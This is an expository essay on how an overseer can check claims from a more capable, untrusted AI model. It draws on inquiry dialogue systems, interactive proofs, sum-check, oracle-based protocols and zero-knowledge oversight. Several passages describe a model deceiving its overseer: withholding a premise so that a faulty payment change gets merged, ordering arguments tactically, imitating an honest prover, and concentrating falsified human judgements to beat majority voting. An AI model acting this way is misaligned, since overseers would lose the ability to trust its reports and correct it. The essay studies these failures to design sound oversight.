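The argumentation theorists Doug Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by what the participants know at the start, their shared goal and what each participant wants. *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002) gives rules for three of these types. In an information-seeking dialogue, one party asks a question that it believes the other can answer. In an inquiry, the parties work together on a question that neither can answer. In a persuasion dialogue, one party tries to get the other to adopt a view it does not yet hold. The other main types include negotiation and deliberation about a joint plan.

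A conversation between an overseer and a model can be information-seeking, inquiry or persuasion. If she asks whether a function accepts empty input, and the model has read the function, she is seeking information. If she asks whether her company can safely release a change to that function, the answer may depend on both the code, which the model knows, and how the company uses it, which she knows, so the conversation is an inquiry. If the model has already settled on "yes" and argues for it, the conversation is persuasion, even if she thinks it is an inquiry.

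### Arguments that can fail

Black and Hunter (2009) wrote *An Inquiry Dialogue System* with medicine in mind, where knowledge is often uncertain, incomplete and contradictory. Every belief in their system is defeasible, meaning other beliefs can override it. A belief is either a fact, such as "the tests pass", or a rule, such as "if the tests pass, the change is safe". Each belief has a preference level, with level 1 the strongest. A doctor might give an established clinical guideline a stronger level than the result of a small trial.

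An argument consists of a claim and a minimal, consistent set of beliefs from which the claim follows. It is only as strong as its weakest belief, so a level 1 fact and a level 3 rule make a level 3 argument. One argument attacks another if its claim contradicts the other's claim or any step on the way to it. The attack succeeds if the attacking argument is at least as strong as the part it attacks.

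A successful attacker may face successful attacks of its own, so the system arranges the arguments in a tree. The original argument is at the root, and each argument's successful attackers are directly below it. An argument with no successful attackers stands. Any other argument stands only if all its attackers fail. For example, if B attacks A and C attacks B, then C stands, B fails and A stands. Further conditions keep the parties from arguing in circles or contradicting themselves along a branch.

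These strengths are not additive. A Bayesian overseer becomes more confident when separate sensors agree, but in Black and Hunter's system, a hundred level 3 arguments against a change cannot defeat one level 2 argument for it. On the other hand, the parties need no prior probabilities. They only have to rank their beliefs on the same scale, though this is also a substantial assumption. Parsons and colleagues, who use similar levels, assume outright that both parties agree on them.

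### How the parties talk

The parties take turns. On each turn, a party either opens a dialogue on a topic, asserts an argument together with the beliefs that support it, or closes the current dialogue. The dialogue ends only when both parties close it on consecutive turns, so a party that has closed can still respond if the other brings up something new. Each party has a commitment store, a public list of the beliefs it has used in its assertions. A party can build arguments from its own beliefs and those in the other's commitment store.

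In a warrant inquiry, the parties build a tree of arguments to determine whether a claim stands. In an argument inquiry, they start from a rule and look for what they need to construct an argument. If the rule is "if A and B, then C", they look for arguments for A, B and C. In the switch example, the model opens an argument inquiry on "if the switch is up, the machine is on". The overseer asserts that the switch is up, and the model can then assert that the machine is on.

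The parties open argument inquiries inside a warrant inquiry, and further argument inquiries inside those when a condition such as A depends on another rule. Without this nesting, they could miss counterarguments that depend on beliefs the other party has not yet stated. An earlier inquiry protocol by Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons could miss them because it let agents exchange arguments but not build them jointly.

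The protocol keeps the parties on the topic. In a warrant inquiry, for instance, a party may assert an argument only if it is the first one for the topic or would change the tree. But several moves are usually legal at once, and closing is always one of them. Black and Hunter therefore add an "exhaustive strategy" that picks a single move:

- If the party can build an argument that it may legally assert, it asserts it.
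- Otherwise, if it believes a rule on which it may legally open an argument inquiry, it opens one.
- It closes only if it can do neither.

A party that follows this strategy never makes up a premise, because it builds arguments only from its own beliefs and the other party's assertions.

### A dialogue about a code change

Suppose an overseer must decide whether to merge a change to her company's payment software. The model has read the code and run the tests. The overseer knows that the company's bank charges the customer for every payment request, including repeats. Their relevant beliefs are as follows.

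| Party | Belief | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The tests pass | 1 |
| Model | The change resends payment requests that time out | 1 |
| Model | The change renames 40 variables | 1 |
| Overseer | If the tests pass, the change is safe | 3 |
| Overseer | If the change resends payment requests, it is not safe | 2 |

Neither party can on its own build an argument about safety, because the model has only facts and the overseer has only rules. If both follow the exhaustive strategy, the dialogue takes 15 moves.

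| Move | Party | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overseer | Opens a warrant inquiry on "the change is safe" |
| 2 | Model | Closes, since it has nothing to contribute yet |
| 3 | Overseer | Opens an argument inquiry on "if the tests pass, the change is safe" |
| 4 | Model | Asserts that the tests pass |
| 5 | Overseer | Asserts that the change is safe because the tests pass |
| 6–7 | Both | Close the argument inquiry |
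| 8 | Model | Closes the warrant inquiry |
| 9 | Overseer | Opens an argument inquiry on "if the change resends payment requests, it is not safe" |
| 10 | Model | Asserts that the change resends payment requests |
| 11 | Overseer | Asserts that the change is not safe because it resends payment requests |
| 12–13 | Both | Close the argument inquiry |
| 14–15 | Both | Close the warrant inquiry |

The argument for safety has level 3 and the argument against it has level 2, so the attack succeeds. Nothing defeats the attacking argument, so the argument for safety fails and the overseer does not merge the change. The model never mentions the 40 variables, because neither party has a rule that makes them relevant.

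Black and Hunter's medical example has the same structure. A surgeon knows that one kind of breast pain calls for a mammogram and that pregnancy is a stronger reason against one. The patient's records show both the pain and the pregnancy. The surgeon's software and the patient's software must exchange this information before either can conclude that the argument for a mammogram fails.

### Why the dialogue matches the pooled beliefs

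Black and Hunter compare the outcome of each dialogue with what a single reasoner would conclude if it held both parties' beliefs. The parties could instead share everything they believe, but some information, such as medical records, is private, and the full sets of beliefs may be too large to send.

An argument inquiry is sound if every argument it produces can be built from the two parties' pooled beliefs. It is complete if it produces every argument for the claims under investigation that can be built from those beliefs. Black and Hunter proved that argument inquiries have both properties whenever both parties follow the exhaustive strategy, regardless of how the beliefs are divided between them.

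For warrant inquiries, write Σ₁ and Σ₂ for the two parties' beliefs, C for everything in their commitment stores at the end, and A for the first argument that either party asserts for the topic. T(A, X) is the tree with A at its root that someone could build from the beliefs in X. The theorem is that

T(A, C) = T(A, Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂).

A therefore stands at the end of the dialogue exactly when it would stand if the parties had pooled all their beliefs.

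One half of the proof shows that the dialogue's tree cannot contain anything missing from the pooled tree, because every belief in a commitment store came from one of the parties.

For the other half, suppose the pooled tree contains a counterargument that the dialogue's tree lacks, and take one as close to the root as possible. The argument it attacks is then already public. If one party can build the counterargument alone, asserting it would change the tree, so under the strategy that party cannot close until someone has asserted it. If neither can build it alone, one of them still holds the rule from which its claim follows, and that party has to open an argument inquiry on the rule before closing. The same reasoning applies to each condition of the rule, and to the conditions of any further rules, down to plain facts. So once both parties have closed, the dialogue's tree contains every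 counterargument in the pooled tree.

The dialogue must end because each party has finitely many beliefs. The parties can therefore build only finitely many arguments and open inquiries on only finitely many rules, and they may not repeat an argument or an inquiry.

Completeness is easy to lose. In a simpler inquiry protocol that Parsons and colleagues analysed, the parties take turns adding links to a single chain of reasoning. Suppose the overseer knows two rules, that a change is safe if it has a formal proof and that it is safe if a senior engineer has approved it, and the model knows that a senior engineer has approved it. If the overseer starts with the rule about formal proofs, the model has nothing to add and the dialogue fails, although together they had a good argument that the change is safe. The exhaustive strategy prevents this by making the overseer try both rules.

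Black and Hunter's theorem for warrant inquiries covers only the first argument asserted for the topic. Suppose that argument relies on test results, and a counterargument shows that the tests ran on an old version of the code. The dialogue then returns nothing, even if the parties also have a formal proof of safety that nobody can fault. Which argument they raise first depends on an arbitrary numbering of facts and rules. An overseer should therefore treat a negative result as the failure of one argument for her claim, since another may succeed.

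The theorems also set no practical limit on length. In the earlier problem of faulty components, suppose the overseer plans to use 500,000 components and has a rule for each one that the plan is unsafe if that component is faulty. Each rule takes four moves even when the component works. She opens an argument inquiry, both parties close it, and the model closes the warrant inquiry before she opens the next argument inquiry. Confirming that nothing is wrong therefore takes about two million moves. The number of arguments can also grow quickly. If a claim depends on 20 conditions and the parties can establish each in two ways, there are 2^20 arguments for it, over a million, and the strategy as defined has them assert every one. Black's doctoral thesis gives another strategy that builds a smaller tree and is still sound and complete.

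### Leaving out a premise

Suppose in the dialogue about the code change, the model closes at move 10 instead of asserting that the change resends payment requests. The overseer has nothing to add, so she closes too, and both then close the warrant inquiry. The only argument about safety in the transcript is that the change is safe because the tests pass. No other argument defeats it, so she merges the change, which will charge some customers twice.

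The model has asserted nothing false and made only legal moves. It has broken the exhaustive strategy, but the overseer cannot tell, because whether a move follows the strategy depends on the model's private beliefs. An honest model would have produced the same transcript if the change did not resend anything.

In an argument inquiry, an undisclosed premise can make the parties miss an argument, but it cannot lead them to one that the pooled beliefs do not support. In a warrant inquiry, an undisclosed premise can prevent the counterargument that would have defeated a bad claim, which makes the dialogue unsound as well as incomplete.

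In this case the overseer has a clue, because she opened the inquiry about resending. She knows that one fact would overturn the conclusion, and she can search the code for it. Any rule of hers that the model doesn't answer gives her something she could check in the same way. But she gets no clue if the model holds both the rule about resending and the fact. An honest model would then assert the whole counterargument at move 8. If the model closes instead, the dialogue ends at move 9 without anyone having mentioned resending.

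A model might withhold a premise because it wants the change merged, but under weaker protocols the same failure can happen between two honest parties. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) gives a case that fits the code change if the model also believes that passing tests make a change safe. The overseer asks whether the change is safe. The model says yes, because the tests pass, and she accepts this because she has no argument against it. She does not know that the change resends anything, while the model does not know that resending matters. The exhaustive strategy avoids this by making her open an inquiry on her rule about resending.

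The order of arguments can also affect whether the overseer accepts a conclusion. The following story has the same structure as an example in the same paper, in which all beliefs are equally strong. The model argues that a service will stay up during an update, and it has two arguments for this, one that the old server will keep running and one that the new server will take over. The overseer believes that the old server will keep running and that the two servers cannot run at once. If the model gives the argument about the old server, she accepts the conclusion. If it starts with the argument about the new server, she gains a premise that she can use to attack both arguments, and she does not accept the conclusion even if the model then gives the argument about the old server. A model that can predict this will start with the argument about the old server.

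Parsons and colleagues proved that the order of the exchange does not affect the outcome exactly when the parties accept all and only the claims that hold up given their combined knowledge. They point out that a designer of self-interested agents may want a protocol that leaves room for clever tactics, whereas someone who wants to stop one party from misleading the other will want the parties' knowledge to fix the outcome in advance. An overseer usually has the second aim.

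Fan and Toni's *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues* splits cooperation into two requirements. A truthful agent states only what it believes, and a thorough agent does not pass its turn while it still has a legal, truthful contribution to make. The model that closes at move 10 is truthful but not thorough, so training a model never to state a falsehood would not prevent the double charges.

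Fan and Toni use a form of argumentation in which some premises are assumptions that hold until someone proves the contrary. They illustrate it with two jurors from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, who must acquit a boy unless the evidence proves him guilty. The jurors assume that both witnesses are believable. Juror 8 knows that one witness contradicts the other, and he has a rule against believing the second witness if that witness has poor eyesight. Juror 9 knows about the poor eyesight. Neither could justify an acquittal alone, but together they can reject both witnesses. Fan and Toni prove soundness and completeness for inquiry and information-seeking dialogues in which the agents follow suitable strategies.

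The moves alone do not show which type of dialogue is taking place. Black and Hunter note that an existing persuasion system produces dialogues very similar to theirs, and that the two systems differ in how agents choose among legal moves. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a system that chooses its arguments by predicting what the listener believes and cares about. In an experiment with human participants, it did better than a version that ignored both. In their example, a street fundraiser for a hospital guesses that a passer-by is a professor. The fundraiser mentions the hospital's cancer research and leaves out its equipment for deaf people because the research is more likely to persuade a professor, though both reasons for donating may be true.

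### What the guarantees assume

The theorems assume that each party has a finite set of beliefs that stays fixed during the dialogue, and that both parties share a logical language, disclose everything relevant, and have enough time to find and state every argument. The assumption most likely to fail depends on how the model differs from the overseer.

| Difference between model and overseer | Assumption most at risk | What can go wrong |
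|---|---|---|
| The model has seen more | None, if the evidence is manageable | The theorems can apply as stated |
| The model can compute more | Enough time to find every argument | The overseer misses an argument whose premises she already has |
| The model has concepts she lacks | A shared logical language | The model cannot state a premise in terms that connect with her rules |
| The model has other aims | Full disclosure | The model withholds a premise and the conclusion changes |

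The assumption of fixed beliefs may fail in any of these cases. People change their minds while they talk, and a language model may answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, which can make it hard to say what the model believes.

The computing assumption is demanding even for small sets of beliefs. Parsons and colleagues studied arguments in ordinary propositional logic, where beliefs can combine "and", "or" and "not" freely. To find an argument, a party must find a consistent subset of its beliefs and show that the conclusion holds in every case where those beliefs are true. With 50 beliefs there are about 10¹⁵ subsets. Parsons and colleagues proved that deciding whether any argument exists for a given conclusion is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Such a problem would still be as hard as any in NP for someone who could solve every NP problem in a single step. Deciding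 whether someone else's argument has a counterargument is just as hard.

Black and Hunter's simple rules make it quick to check an argument once somebody has stated it, but one of the parties still has to find it. The model can do some of this searching for the overseer, but only with the beliefs she has made public. If a counterargument depends on several things that only she knows, and she does not notice how they combine, the model cannot find it either.

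Even when every assumption holds, completeness is relative to what the parties believe. If neither of them knew that the bank charges for repeated requests, a sound and complete dialogue would approve the code change. Fan and Toni's jurors make a subtler mistake. They reject one witness for contradicting a second, then reject the second for poor eyesight. But if the second witness is unreliable, the contradiction is a much weaker reason to doubt the first. Neither juror has a rule that links the two points, so more discussion under the same protocol would not reveal the mistake.

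Pooled beliefs may also be the wrong standard. Black and Hunter give the example of a medical student discussing a diagnosis with a consultant. The best outcome might be what the consultant would conclude without the student's beliefs. Similarly, an overseer's false rule at level 1 can defeat the model's correct argument at level 2, and this still counts as a success under the theorem. The overseer could give her own beliefs weaker levels on subjects the model understands better, but the model's claims would then win more often, including its false ones.

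### Unstated premises

The system requires each party to state every premise of an argument. But Black and Hunter (2008), in *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System*, point out that the arguments people give are normally enthymemes, which leave some premises for the listener to fill in.

If the model says "the tests pass, so the change is safe", it has left out the rule that connects the two. The overseer might supply "if the tests pass, including those that use the bank's real system, the change is safe", but the model may have meant only the tests that run on a developer's own computer. They would agree on the conclusion while holding different arguments for it, and her commitments would include a premise the model never offered. She might also know a good objection to the model's actual rule but never raise it, because she did not realise the model was relying on that rule.

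She can ask for the missing rule, but spelling out every premise would make the dialogue much longer. In *Towards a sound and complete dialogue system for handling enthymemes*, Xydis, Hampson and colleagues (2021) aim to recover both guarantees for dialogues in which speakers leave premises out.

### Explaining a conclusion through dialogue

Argument dialogues can also explain a conclusion drawn from a single set of beliefs that contains contradictions. In *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, Ho and Schlobach (2025) have a proponent defend an answer while an opponent raises every objection it can. An ordinary explanation might list only the facts behind the answer, but the dialogue also shows the reasoning steps, the objections and the replies.

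In their example, a university database contains conflicting facts about a man called Victor, and a user asks whether he is a researcher. The proponent argues that he is, because he teaches a graduate course. Only full professors teach graduate courses, and full professors are researchers. The opponent replies that Victor is a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. The proponent answers that Victor also teaches the undergraduate course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers cannot be teaching assistants. The opponent has no further objection and concedes.

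However, someone could defend the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant just as successfully from the same database. Ho and Schlobach therefore count "Victor is a researcher" only as a possible answer, meaning that it follows from at least one of the largest consistent subsets of the facts. An answer that follows from all of these subsets has stronger support, and they proved that their dialogues are sound and complete for several such standards of support. An overseer who read only the dialogue about Victor the researcher would see a claim that had survived every objection. She would have to ask for a dialogue defending the claim that he is a teaching assistant to find out that the facts support it equally well.

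## Checking the claims of one untrusted model

The soundness of an inquiry dialogue depends on both parties following the strategy, so the dialogue can go wrong if the model withholds a premise. An interactive proof has a stronger kind of soundness, which holds whatever the model sends. In such a proof, the model is the prover, which argues for a claim, and the overseer is the verifier, who checks it.

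Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined interactive proofs between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier who has limited time but can toss coins. An honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover can convince her of a false one, except with small probability. The verifier therefore has to trust her own coin tosses but not the prover.

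### Random questions that expose a lie

In one of their examples, we square a number below 15 that shares no factor with 15 and divide the result by 15. The remainder is always 1 or 4, so 1 and 4 are "squares modulo 15" and the other numbers that share no factor with 15, such as 2, are not.

Suppose the model claims that 2 is not a square modulo 15. The overseer secretly tosses a coin and picks a random number z from 1 to 14 that has no common factor with 15 except 1. If the coin lands heads, she sends the model the remainder when z² is divided by 15. If it lands tails, she sends the remainder for 2z² instead. The model must say how the coin landed. This is easy if the claim is true, because heads always gives 1 or 4 and tails always gives 2 or 8.

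Now suppose the model falsely claims that 4 is not a square. Heads gives 1 or 4 with equal probability. Tails gives the remainder of 4z², which is also 1 or 4 with equal probability. The number she sends contains no information about the coin, so the model can only guess. It has about one chance in a million of getting 20 such questions right.

The overseer could check every case herself for 15. Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no fast way to do this for a number hundreds of digits long whose factors she doesn't know. The test still works because she builds each question from a coin toss whose result she knows, so she can mark the answer without being able to work it out herself.

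### Checking a sum with too many terms to add

For several years, computer scientists thought that interactive proofs could verify little beyond NP. They doubted that a prover could convince a weak verifier that a problem has no solution. But on 13 December 1989, according to a timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, from Boston University, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced a protocol for verifying such claims. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir announced a result establishing exactly which problems interactive proofs can verify.

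Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that IP, the class of claims a verifier can check in polynomial time using interaction and randomness, equals PSPACE, the class of claims a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. PSPACE contains NP, as well as the corresponding claims that no solution exists and questions such as who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

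Both results use polynomials to turn a claim about many values into a claim about one random point. The sum-check protocol, described in MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), is the simplest example. Let

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁,

with all arithmetic modulo 101, so that only remainders on division by 101 count. The model must report the sum of g over the four cases in which x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 3.

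The model first sends a formula for the sum over x₂ alone, with x₁ left as a variable X. The correct formula is 3X. The overseer checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number from 0 to 100 to replace x₁. They repeat this for x₂, and then the overseer calculates g once, at the two random numbers. In the table, she picks 5 and then 7.

| Step | Honest model, claiming 3 | Lying model, claiming 4 |
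|---|---|---|
| Model's first formula | 3X | 4X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Value at 5, which becomes the new claim | 15 | 20 |
| Model's second formula | 5X + 5 | 10X + 5 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Value at 7 | 40 | 75 |
| Overseer's own calculation of g(5, 7) | 40, so she accepts | 40, so she rejects |

The lying model passes every check until the last. It could not send 3X, whose values add up to 3, so it had to send a different straight line. Two different lines modulo 101 agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values. If the overseer picks that value, the new claim is true and the model can answer honestly from then on. If she doesn't, the new claim is false too, and the model avoids detection only if she picks such a value in the next round. The probability that it avoids detection is therefore at most 1 − (100/101)², just under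 2%.

For a polynomial g with m variables, none raised to a power above d, the chance that a false claim about the sum escapes detection is at most md/p when the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p. The sum has 2^m terms, but the overseer needs only m rounds and has to evaluate g only once.

An overseer can use this to check a logical claim once someone has translated the claim into a polynomial. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. Suppose a machine has a hundred switches, and the model claims that none of the 2^100 settings causes a fault. If the overseer has a logical formula for when faults occur, she can turn it into a polynomial that is 1 for a dangerous setting and 0 for a safe one. The model's claim is then that the polynomial's values over all the settings sum to 0. With a 128-bit prime and no variable raised to a power above 10,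 a false claim passes all 100 rounds with probability below one in 10³⁵.

Unlike in set disjointness, both parties have all the evidence here, and the overseer only lacks the time to try every setting.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) uses the same idea to verify the number of ways to match N boys with N girls into willing pairs. The verifier splits a claim about a large table of possible pairs into claims about smaller tables, then merges those claims two at a time by asking about a random mixture of their tables. Shamir extended the method to claims that alternate between "for every" and "there is", using extra variables to keep the polynomials' degrees low.

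These dialogues probably can't be limited to a fixed number of rounds. Lund and colleagues note that if they could, a series of complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different would be the same.

In Shamir's protocol, an honest prover can also take exponentially longer to prove a result than to compute it, according to MIT's notes. "Doubly efficient" proofs, introduced by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum in 2008, keep the prover's work polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the length of the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. Neural networks add another difficulty because computers round their numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, adapts the sum-check protocol to claims that a sum is approximately right. The adapted protocol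 catches large errors more reliably than small ones.

### What no questioning can verify

Sum-check works because the overseer already has the formula, and the formula determines the answer. Suppose instead that the model has read the only copy of a maintenance log, which no longer exists, and the overseer asks whether the log recorded a leak. Everything she can observe or test is the same whether it did or not, so she cannot check the model's answer.

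Even if the log recorded a leak, the model can work out what an honest model would have said if there had been none, and say that. The overseer then receives the same messages and test results as she would if there had been no leak. So if she accepts a true report of "no leak" 95% of the time, she will also accept a false one 95% of the time. Asking more questions, or choosing them at random, doesn't help, because the model can imitate an honest model's answers to those too.

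The argument holds only if the lying model can produce whatever an honest one would have produced. For example, if the engineer who wrote the log would have given an honest model a digitally signed statement that there was no leak, the overseer can expose the lie by asking for that statement, provided the lying model cannot forge the signature. Without such evidence, the overseer has to rely on training having made the model honest.

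A weaker form of the limit applies when she can check part of the evidence. Suppose the model claims that all of 1,000 records are in order, and she has time to read 20. However she chooses them, some record has at most a 2% chance of being read. If that is the only bad record and the model behaves as if all the records were good, her chance of accepting the claim drops by at most two percentage points. If she accepts true claims 95% of the time, she accepts this false one at least 93% of the time. An honest model could name the bad record, and she would need to read only that one.

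### When the computation asks for human judgement

Many tasks an overseer cares about depend on human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be right, and only a person can tell whether one is. They represent the person as an oracle, which anyone can query but nobody can look inside.

Sum-check fails here at its last step. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a contract has a penalty clause and 0 if not, x₂ is 1 if it names a court and 0 if not, and g is a lawyer's verdict. The lawyer can judge all four combinations, but the overseer needs g(5, 7), and those inputs don't describe any contract. If g were a written formula, she could calculate this value by replacing the formula's parts with arithmetic, but the lawyer's judgement has no written parts she can replace.

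In complexity theory, a result relativises if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Before anyone proved it, Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some claims that no solution exists have no interactive proof. Lund and colleagues thought their theorem was the first to go against a published oracle result.

Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have since ruled out efficient single-prover verification for oracle computations in general. As with the 1,000 records, the reason is that an overseer who checks only a few of 10,000 judgements will probably miss a single false one, even when the result depends on every judgement. One way around this is to add a second model that points out the false judgement, as in debate.

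Chen and colleagues keep a single model and restrict the computation instead. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the output must also stay the same when wrong answers change those questions. Their most efficient protocol has three steps.

1. The model lists every question that the computation asks and the answer to each, and sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It cannot change an entry later without her noticing.
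2. The model proves, in a form short enough for her to check, that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output.
3. She picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the person those questions and compares the answers with the list.

For ε = 5%, she needs 40 human judgements. The output is right if no more than 5% of the list is wrong. If more than 5% is wrong, all 40 judgements agree with the list at most 13% of the time, and 120 judgements would lower that to about 0.2%. She needs the same number of judgements whether the list has 10,000 entries or a million.

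The short version of the protocol is secure only against a model that cannot break the cryptography, which is a significant assumption about a system more capable than its overseer. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against a model with unlimited computing power, but in which the overseer's work grows with the number of judgements and with how many layers of questions depend on earlier answers.

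It is harder to tell whether real tasks are robust. Suppose the task is to determine whether readers find fewer than 10% of a document's passages misleading. If the true figure is 2%, a few wrong answers won't change the result. But a single bad clause can make the contract unacceptable, so one wrong answer could change the result there. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer may make many tasks robust, though they leave a formal account for later work.

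Majority voting would not be enough for the contract. Suppose 11 people judge each of 10,000 clauses, and one clause is bad. A model could make that clause look acceptable by falsifying only six of the 110,000 answers. Forty random checks would have about a 0.2% chance of finding any of the six. Majority voting works well against honest mistakes scattered across the clauses, but a model that can identify the bad clause can put all its false answers there.

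Their other protocol needs no robustness but requires the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. The model commits to one polynomial that encodes the computation's questions and another that encodes the answers. The overseer picks a random point and checks with a single oracle query that the two match there. A false set of answers would match at only a tiny fraction of the points, as in sum-check.

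People can't answer questions at such points, but someone can encode a database so that it has a value at each of them. The value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so the overseer needs a trusted party to calculate it.

Both protocols assume that the overseer can describe the computation, even if she cannot carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody knows how to break the task into steps.

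### When the overseer makes mistakes

In the oracle framework, the person's judgement defines the right answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a human verifier who may misread what she checks. In their example, a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements in advance, picks one at random in each round, and compares the model's answer with the original records.

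Let q be an upper bound on the probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. If one of J requirements fails and she picks among them evenly, q is 1 − 1/J. If she performs a check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

She starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ each time a check passes. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it when her score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, she accepts at a score of 20.

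If the claim is false, each round multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so on average the score never grows. A score that starts at 1 therefore has a probability of at most 1/20 of ever reaching 20. This holds whatever the model says, even if it adapts its answers to the overseer's earlier questions.

She may also reject a true claim, because each round is another chance for her to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ over n rounds. If ac is 0.95, this lower bound is 0.95¹⁰ over ten rounds, or about 0.60.

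The table shows both risks when q is 1/2, c is 0.95 and the model always answers adequately. The last row uses a less strict rule than the paper's and assumes that the same rates hold after a failed check.

| Rule for accepting | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 checks pass | 4.0% | 77% |
| All 10 checks pass | 0.16% | 60% |
| At least 9 of 10 checks pass | 1.6% | 91% |

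Adding rounds under the strict rule makes the overseer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. Allowing one failure in ten checks makes both errors less likely than under the five-check rule, so an overseer who knows she makes mistakes should not reject a claim after a single failed check.

Weak checks make the problem much worse. If the schedule has 20 requirements and c is again 0.95, she needs 62 successful random checks to reach a score of 20, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes falls to 4%. She would do better to go through the list once, which takes only 20 checks. A false claim then has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a true claim has at least a 36% chance. Random selection is useful mainly when the list is too long to finish.

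The organiser may also want to follow up on something suspicious. Her follow-up questions don't automatically count as evidence, because the model's answers may have steered her toward harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues let her mix them with random checks at a rate fixed in advance. If half her checks are random, the guaranteed chance of finding a conflict in each round is half what it would be if they all were.

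Splitting a hard check into easy ones can still be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five quick random tests of a claimed product, each of which misses an error at most half the time. Based on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person, they calculate a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product with direct multiplication and a 3.3% risk with the five tests, against a target of 5%. Direct multiplication also meets the target if they halve its assumed difficulty.

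Both a and c therefore matter a great deal, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure c for people. Language models played both roles in their simulations.

### Being convinced without learning

A proof can convince the overseer that a claim is true without teaching her anything else. Goldwasser and colleagues called such a proof zero-knowledge. They defined it as one in which the overseer could have generated everything she sees during the exchange herself, with the same or nearly the same probabilities, if someone had told her that the claim was true.

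The example with squares comes close. If the overseer follows the rules and the claim is true, the model only tells her how her own coins landed, which she already knows. She can become practically certain that a number is not a square without learning why. But if she breaks the rules and sends 42, she learns whether 42 is a square, which she may have had no quick way to find out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a protocol that also protects the model from an overseer who breaks the rules.

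Lund and colleagues note that, if certain standard cryptographic tools exist, Shamir's theorem gives a zero-knowledge proof for every claim in PSPACE. So an overseer can be convinced of a very wide range of claims without gaining any new understanding. She may know that a plan is safe but not whether a slightly different plan would be, so she would have to go back to the model for each new plan.

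The parties sometimes want secrecy. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an AI system that has designed a drug molecule. The molecule's structure is a trade secret, but a possible business partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain tests run by a laboratory, which acts as an oracle.

They proved that zero knowledge is impossible for such computations in general, even if the partner can take far longer to check than the computation takes to run. Their proof applies the argument about the lost maintenance log to a table of independent random results, with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. Suppose no molecule passes every test. A lying prover can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and otherwise behave honestly. Unless the partner has that molecule tested, she sees exactly what she would see if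 it had passed. To catch the lie, she must send the molecule to the laboratory, which requires knowing its structure.

The same holds in a debate if only the honest prover knows the secret, but if both provers know it, a dishonest one can reveal it.

The laboratory can solve this problem by digitally signing each result. The prover can then show, in zero knowledge, that it has a complete set of validly signed results that supports its claim. A lying prover can no longer imitate an honest one, because it cannot forge the signatures. The partner can check the proof quickly and needs no laboratory tests of her own.

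Chiesa and colleagues also propose signatures as a general method of oversight that requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. However, someone trustworthy has to sign the answers and protect the signing key. When the oracle is a person, the method also loses the main advantage of the protocol for robust computations, in which the model can predict most of the 10,000 human judgements and a person checks only 40. With signatures, a person has to make and sign all 10,000, because a prediction is not enough.

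### How much data an untrusted helper can save

An overseer may want a rule she can reuse, such as one that predicts which machines will fail. She could learn the rule from data herself or get it from a model that has more data. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) asked how much data she needs to check a rule from an untrusted source. They call such checking PAC verification, after the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning.

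The overseer can easily measure how often a given rule is wrong. If it makes mistakes in about 12% of cases, roughly a thousand random examples are enough to estimate that figure to within two percentage points. But the model may have withheld a better rule. The overseer wants to know that the rule she was given is nearly as good as the best one in some class of rules, and she can't learn from her thousand examples how well the others do.

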